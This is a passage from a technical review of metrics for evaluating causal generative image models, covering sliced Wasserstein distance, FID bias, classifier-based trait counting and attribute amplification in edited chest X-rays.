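Human annotators can judge only whether an edited face is plausible and whether it preserves the traits they check. They cannot confirm that it is the true counterfactual, since nobody knows how the person would have looked. Discarding more than two thirds of the pairs also favours faces that are easy to edit.

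Edited pairs are even less suitable for testing the population target. The researchers chose original photographs with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people of each sex, so the set's proportions do not represent any population. A system could edit every face in the set convincingly and still generate 491 blond women out of 1,000.

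## How generated images are scored against the reference

Scores for the interventional target compare the full set of generated images with the reference set. Dance and colleagues rely mainly on the sliced Wasserstein distance (SW2). *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* also calculates SW2 from an encoder's codes and adds the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Neither paper reports how many blond people appear in the generated images for CelebA, though this would test hair colour more directly.

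### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures the least total movement needed to turn one collection into another. It is hard to calculate when each item is a picture made of 12,288 numbers, but easy when each item is a single number, because pairing the two collections in order from smallest to largest minimizes that movement.

SW2 uses this shortcut many times. One picks a random direction u, a list of 12,288 weights whose squares add up to 1, and calculates the weighted sum of each picture's pixel values. One then sorts the sums for M generated pictures (p₁ ≤ … ≤ p_M) and for M reference pictures (q₁ ≤ … ≤ q_M). The distance is

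SW2 = √( average over u of (1/M) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² ).

In the CelebA test, pixel values run from −1 to 1. Adding 0.05 to every value in every picture would give an SW2 of 0.05.

A wrong mix of hair colours can produce an SW2 of similar size. Suppose blond hair raises a fifth of the pixel values by 0.5 and changes nothing else. If 49.1% of the women are blond instead of 30%, the difference between the two average pictures alone makes SW2 at least 0.191 × 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.043. SW2 is at most √0.191 × 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.098, which corresponds to recolouring the hair of 191 in every 1,000 women.

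The score therefore gives more weight to traits that cover a large area or stand out. If glasses raised only 1% of the pixel values by 0.5, both limits would be less than a quarter as large for the same error in the share of people wearing them. Each random direction also mixes all parts of the picture, so SW2 is a poor test of fine details such as whether the eyes match.

The version of the score for codes compares the encoder's outputs, each of which is 4,096 numbers for a 256-by-256 CelebA picture. It misses anything the encoder discards and doesn't show whether the decoder turns the generated codes into convincing faces. Because the MMD flow reduces a related distance between codes, a low score on codes is less surprising than a low score on pixels.

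### Fréchet inception distance

FID compares features that a neural network called Inception, trained to recognise objects, extracts from the pictures. Let μ and A be the mean and covariance matrix of the 2,048 features in the reference, and ν and B those in the generated pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, give the formula

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr( (A^½ B A^½)^½ ),

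where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with these means and covariances. For a single feature, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID may rise very little when the hair-colour mix is wrong, because it squares a difference that is already small. Among women, a feature that is 1 for blond hair and 0 for brown has a mean of 0.491 in the observed distribution and 0.300 in the target, with standard deviations of 0.500 and 0.458. This difference adds only 0.191² + 0.042² = 0.038 to FID. Even if hair colour changed many features, so that the squared distance between typical blond and brown-haired women was 20 instead of 1, the wrong mix would add less than 1, which a slight loss of sharpness could easily outweigh.

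FID also compares only means and covariances. If the hair feature followed a bell curve with mean 0.300 and standard deviation 0.458, it would add nothing to the score, even though many of the women would have hair between brown and blond.

### Results on CelebA and coloured digits

In the CelebA test by Dance and colleagues, the observed photographs have an SW2 distance from the reference of 0.066 for women and 0.059 for men. Their flow with optimal-transport pairing reduces these distances to 0.032 and 0.035. Random pairing gives 0.035 and 0.036, and three training runs are too few to separate the two variants clearly. For men, a flow that starts from random noise ends at 0.149, which is much worse by this measure than returning the observed photographs unchanged.

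The researchers compared these flows with a DoubleGen-style baseline on the ColorMNIST digits 0, 1 and 6. The baseline uses the same kind of network and the same correction but starts from noise. The researchers scored 5,000 generated images of each digit, using 256 random directions for SW2. The table shows averages over the three digits.

| Method | SW2 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleGen-style, from noise | 0.0286 | 95.0 |
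| From observed pictures, random pairs | 0.0195 | 40.4 |
| From observed pictures, optimal transport | 0.0139 | 30.3 |

The ranking by average score is the same under SW2 and FID. For the digit 6, however, replacing noise with observed images lowered FID from 119 to 42 but left SW2 unchanged at 0.0290.

*Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow*, co-written by Dance, compares its MMD flow with flow matching on the two-digit ColorMNIST and CelebA tests. Both methods work on the same codes and generate 2,000 images per group. The SW2 values in this table and later tables are multiplied by 1,000.

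| Pictures | ColorMNIST, SW2 | ColorMNIST, FID | CelebA, SW2 | CelebA, SW2 in codes | CelebA, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 43.4 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 77.0 | 11.1 |
| MMD flow | 9.3 | 30.6 | 26.6 | 51.3 | 11.6 |
| Flow matching, plug-in | 11.4 | 32.0 | 32.7 | 62.2 | 11.5 |
| Flow matching, doubly robust, random pairs | 13.9 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 62.4 | 14.6 |
| Flow matching, doubly robust, optimal transport | 11.9 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 67.5 | 15.5 |

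The MMD flow has the lowest pixel SW2 on both tests. Among the flow-matching versions, optimal transport has the highest SW2 on CelebA here, although it had the lowest in the original experiment. The original flows worked on smaller images instead of codes, so the advantage of optimal transport may depend on the set-up.

The MMD flow was also much faster. Fitting and sampling together took 38 seconds on ColorMNIST and about 12 minutes on CelebA. The flow-matching versions took 7 to 27 minutes on ColorMNIST and 2.5 to 8 hours on CelebA, or 11 to 42 times as long. These times exclude encoding and decoding.

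The MMD flow's time advantage shrinks as more pictures are generated. On CelebA, it takes 699 seconds to generate 2,000 pictures of each sex, compared with 22 to 26 seconds for a trained flow. After 14 to 43 such batches, depending on the version, flow matching takes less time overall.

The paper also varied the slope w, which controls how strongly colour predicts the digit in ColorMNIST.

| Slope w | SW2, observed pictures | SW2, after the MMD flow |
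|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.89 | 7.60 |
| 2 | 17.69 | 7.64 |
| 3 | 22.61 | 8.20 |
| 4 | 27.43 | 8.09 |
| 5 | 31.62 | 8.30 |
| 6 | 34.28 | 8.44 |
| 7 | 37.83 | 8.43 |
| 8 | 40.33 | 8.68 |
| 9 | 42.24 | 8.84 |
| 10 | 43.32 | 9.46 |

As the slope rises from 1 to 10, the observed pictures' distance from the reference quadruples, while the distance after the flow grows by only a quarter, from 7.60 to 9.46. There is little confounding to correct at a slope of 1, yet the distance is already 7.60, so much of the 9.46 probably comes from other sources, such as the decoder's errors and chance differences between samples.

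### Where the measures disagree

On CelebA, the MMD flow cuts SW2 by nearly half, from 49.6 for the observed images to 26.6, but FID rises slightly, from 11.08 to 11.57. Another table in the same paper lists the observed images' FID as 11.61, which would make 11.57 a slight improvement. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which is as large as the apparent rise. In the first table, the observed images have a better FID than the output of every method compared, even though their hair colours are wrong.

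The dSprites test shows a similar pattern. SW2 falls from 27.7 to 8.4, while FID hardly changes (36.8 to 36.5). The intervention only moves white shapes around. Inception averages its final features over the whole picture, which probably makes them insensitive to position.

More training data can improve one measure while worsening another. When the ColorMNIST training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 images, SW2 after the flow improved from 10.6 to 9.3, but FID worsened from 28.3 to 30.6.

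The largest disagreement comes from an experiment that started the CelebA flow from random codes instead of the codes of observed photographs.

| Starting codes | SW2 in codes | SW2 in pixels | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed photographs | 51.3 | 26.6 | 11.6 |
| Gaussian noise with the photographs' mean and covariance | 51.3 | 37.8 | 211 |
| Gaussian noise with only each code value's mean and spread matched | 54.2 | 86.2 | 293 |
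| Unadjusted Gaussian noise | 70.3 | 127.5 | 314 |

Photographs and matched noise give the same distance when it is measured on codes, although the pictures from noise are much less realistic. This is probably because the value along each random direction is a sum of 4,096 code values, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve whether or not the codes describe a face. Noise with the right mean and covariance therefore gives nearly the right curve in every direction. The finer relationships among code values that make up an eye or a mouth hardly affect the sums, but the decoder needs them to draw a face.

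A low SW2 in codes is therefore no guarantee of realistic pictures, and a low FID is no guarantee of the right hair colours.

### Comparing too few images

Two random samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so even a perfect model would not score zero. This difference grows as the samples get smaller. This table shows CelebA scores for different numbers of generated images per group.

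| Pictures | SW2, observed | SW2, after the flow | FID, observed | FID, after the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.2 | 70.2 | 36.6 | 75.7 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 24.9 | 37.8 |
| 1,000 | 59.8 | 35.6 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| 2,000 | 48.1 | 26.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

When equal numbers of pictures are compared, SW2 is lower after the flow in every row. Comparing the SW2 of 250 corrected pictures (70.2) with that of 2,000 observed ones (48.1) would make the correction look harmful.

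A perfect model would score about the same as the distance between two independent reference sets, but neither paper reports that distance for CelebA. A rough calculation suggests that it is large enough to matter. If a typical pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pictures, chance differences between the average pictures of two sets of 2,000 would alone produce an SW2 of about 0.5 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) = 0.016. The full distance would be larger, because the sets would also differ in other ways. If the full distance were 0.025, the result of 0.032 for women would be close to the best possible.

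CelebA may not have enough blond men for a second reference set, but splitting the existing one into two halves of 1,000 would at least give a rough baseline.

Chen and colleagues prove that, if the features are Gaussian, the bias of the usual FID estimate can be as large as a constant times d²/n for d features and n pictures. Halving the number of pictures then roughly doubles the bias. They cite an artificial example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) explains that using the same number of pictures for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias also depends on the generator. It adds that different ways of resizing images can change FID greatly, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

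*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) proposes calculating FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. In a simple version, one splits N pictures into a third and two thirds and calculates

2 × FID(2N/3 pictures) − FID(N/3 pictures).

If the bias is c/n, it cancels, because 2 × 3c/(2N) − 3c/N = 0. Chen and colleagues extend this idea to remove further terms of the bias. In tests on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of their extensions was as accurate with 10,000 pictures as the 2019 method was with 50,000. Another new method, which estimates the terms of the bias directly, had the lowest average error with 50,000 pictures and Inception features.

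For the observed CelebA pictures in the table, extrapolation gives 2 × 11.6 − 16.7 = 6.5, so nearly half of their FID may come from the number of pictures scored. The same calculation gives about 3.9 for the corrected pictures, which would mean they have the better FID after all. But the corrected pictures come from separate runs with 1,000 and 2,000 particles, and if smaller runs produce worse pictures, the extrapolated score will be too low.

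The proofs also assume that the reference distribution is known, but the CelebA reference has only 2,000 photographs, fewer than the number of Inception features. Bias from the reference would therefore remain no matter how many images the model generated.

FID is more biased when subgroups are small. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, scored chest X-rays separately for combinations of age, sex and race. They checked their FID rankings with a bias correction and with the kernel inception distance (KID), which has an unbiased estimator. The best model stayed the same in 41 of 42 subgroups after the correction and in 38 with KID.

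The results also depended on the features used to compute FID. The researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data. Their model had the lowest average FID for all 16 with features from a network trained on medical images, but for only 12 with Inception features.

### Counting the trait

A classifier can count how many generated women are blond. With 2,000 independent pictures and a true share of 30%, the margin of error from sampling is about two percentage points. The count directly tests the main claim about hair colour, but a model would also pass if it drew the same blond woman 600 times and the same brown-haired woman 1,400 times.

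An average can hide errors as well. The average red share in ColorMNIST would be the correct 0.5 even if every digit were purple.

Classifier errors are another problem. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) studied them in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* by having people label about 9,000 pictures from each of two GANs. People labeled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 pictures as women, while a classifier with about 97% accuracy labeled 61.0% as women.

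If s is the true share of women, r the share of women whom the classifier recognises and f the share of men it mistakes for women, then

counted share = s × r + (1 − s) × f

s = (counted share − f) / (r − f).

On real test pictures, r was 0.947 and f was 0.017. The correction gave (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 63.8%, which reduced the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. For black hair, a classifier with 88% accuracy counted 59.9% and people counted 64.3%. Correcting the classifier's figure gave 64.1%.

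Teo and colleagues point out that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than these errors. The errors matter less when the same classifier scores both models, because the difference between their counts shrinks by only 7% (r − f = 0.93). But they can still change which model seems closer to the target. With the classifier above, a model that generates exactly 50% women would appear to generate 48.2%, while one that generates 52% would appear to generate 50.1%.

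For hair colour, the correction should use separate error rates for women and men. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people but also labels 10% of brown-haired women and 2% of brown-haired men as blond. A perfect model, with 30% blonds in each sex, would then seem to make 34.0% of women and 28.4% of men blond. Separate corrections recover 30% for both if the classifier makes the same errors on generated pictures as on real ones. Teo and colleagues found this assumption to be a good approximation for their GANs.

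Counting can also cover many traits. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) compares generated pictures with the training data on single traits, such as long hair (single-attribute divergence), and on combinations, such as babies with beards (paired-attribute divergence). *RA-ClipScore* (2026) uses a newer method to score how strongly each picture shows a trait, then approximates the distributions of scores with bell curves. Like FID, this approximation can miss the difference between two distinct hair colours and a range of intermediate shades.

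The choice of attribute pairs matters for the interventional target. In the hair-colour example, a model that copied the training set would generate 30% blonds overall, the same share as in the target, so comparing hair colour alone would show no error. Comparing sex and hair colour jointly would show one, but only if the generated images were compared with the reference set instead of the training data.

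### When a classifier rewards exaggeration

A classifier can also mislead by giving higher scores to exaggerated images. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found this in a model that edits chest X-rays to show how a patient would look with a different sex, race or pleural effusion status (whether fluid has built up around the lungs). Their causal graph treated sex, race and disease as independent, so changing the sex should not have affected signs of disease.

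Xia and colleagues measured the signs of disease with a classifier trained on real X-rays and reported its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random diseased patient than to a random healthy one. The AUC was 94.2% on real images and 97.8% on images in which the model had changed the patient's sex. They call this attribute amplification, because the disease had become easier to recognise. Changing the disease status also raised the AUC for race, from 93.8% to 97.3%.

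The cause was a training step that rewarded the model when classifiers recognised all the intended labels in the edited picture. If a patient had a mild effusion and the classifier gave the original X-ray a disease probability of 65%, training pushed that probability towards 100% even when the requested edit was only to sex or race. Xia and colleagues instead trained the model to keep the original 65%. This cut the increase in disease AUC after a sex edit from 3.6 percentage points to 0.3, and the sex classifier still recognised the new sex almost perfectly.

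The sex classifier had an AUC of 99.8% on the exaggerated pictures, an excellent result by the usual test. When the researchers trained a new sex classifier on these pictures and tested it on real X-rays, its AUC was only 79.6%, compared with 90.0% for one trained on the improved edits and 99.6% for one trained on real X-rays.

The same could happen with hair colour. A model optimised to satisfy a hair-colour classifier might make exactly 30% of the women blond but give them all unnaturally bright hair. The proportion would match the target, but SW2 in pixels would probably rise.
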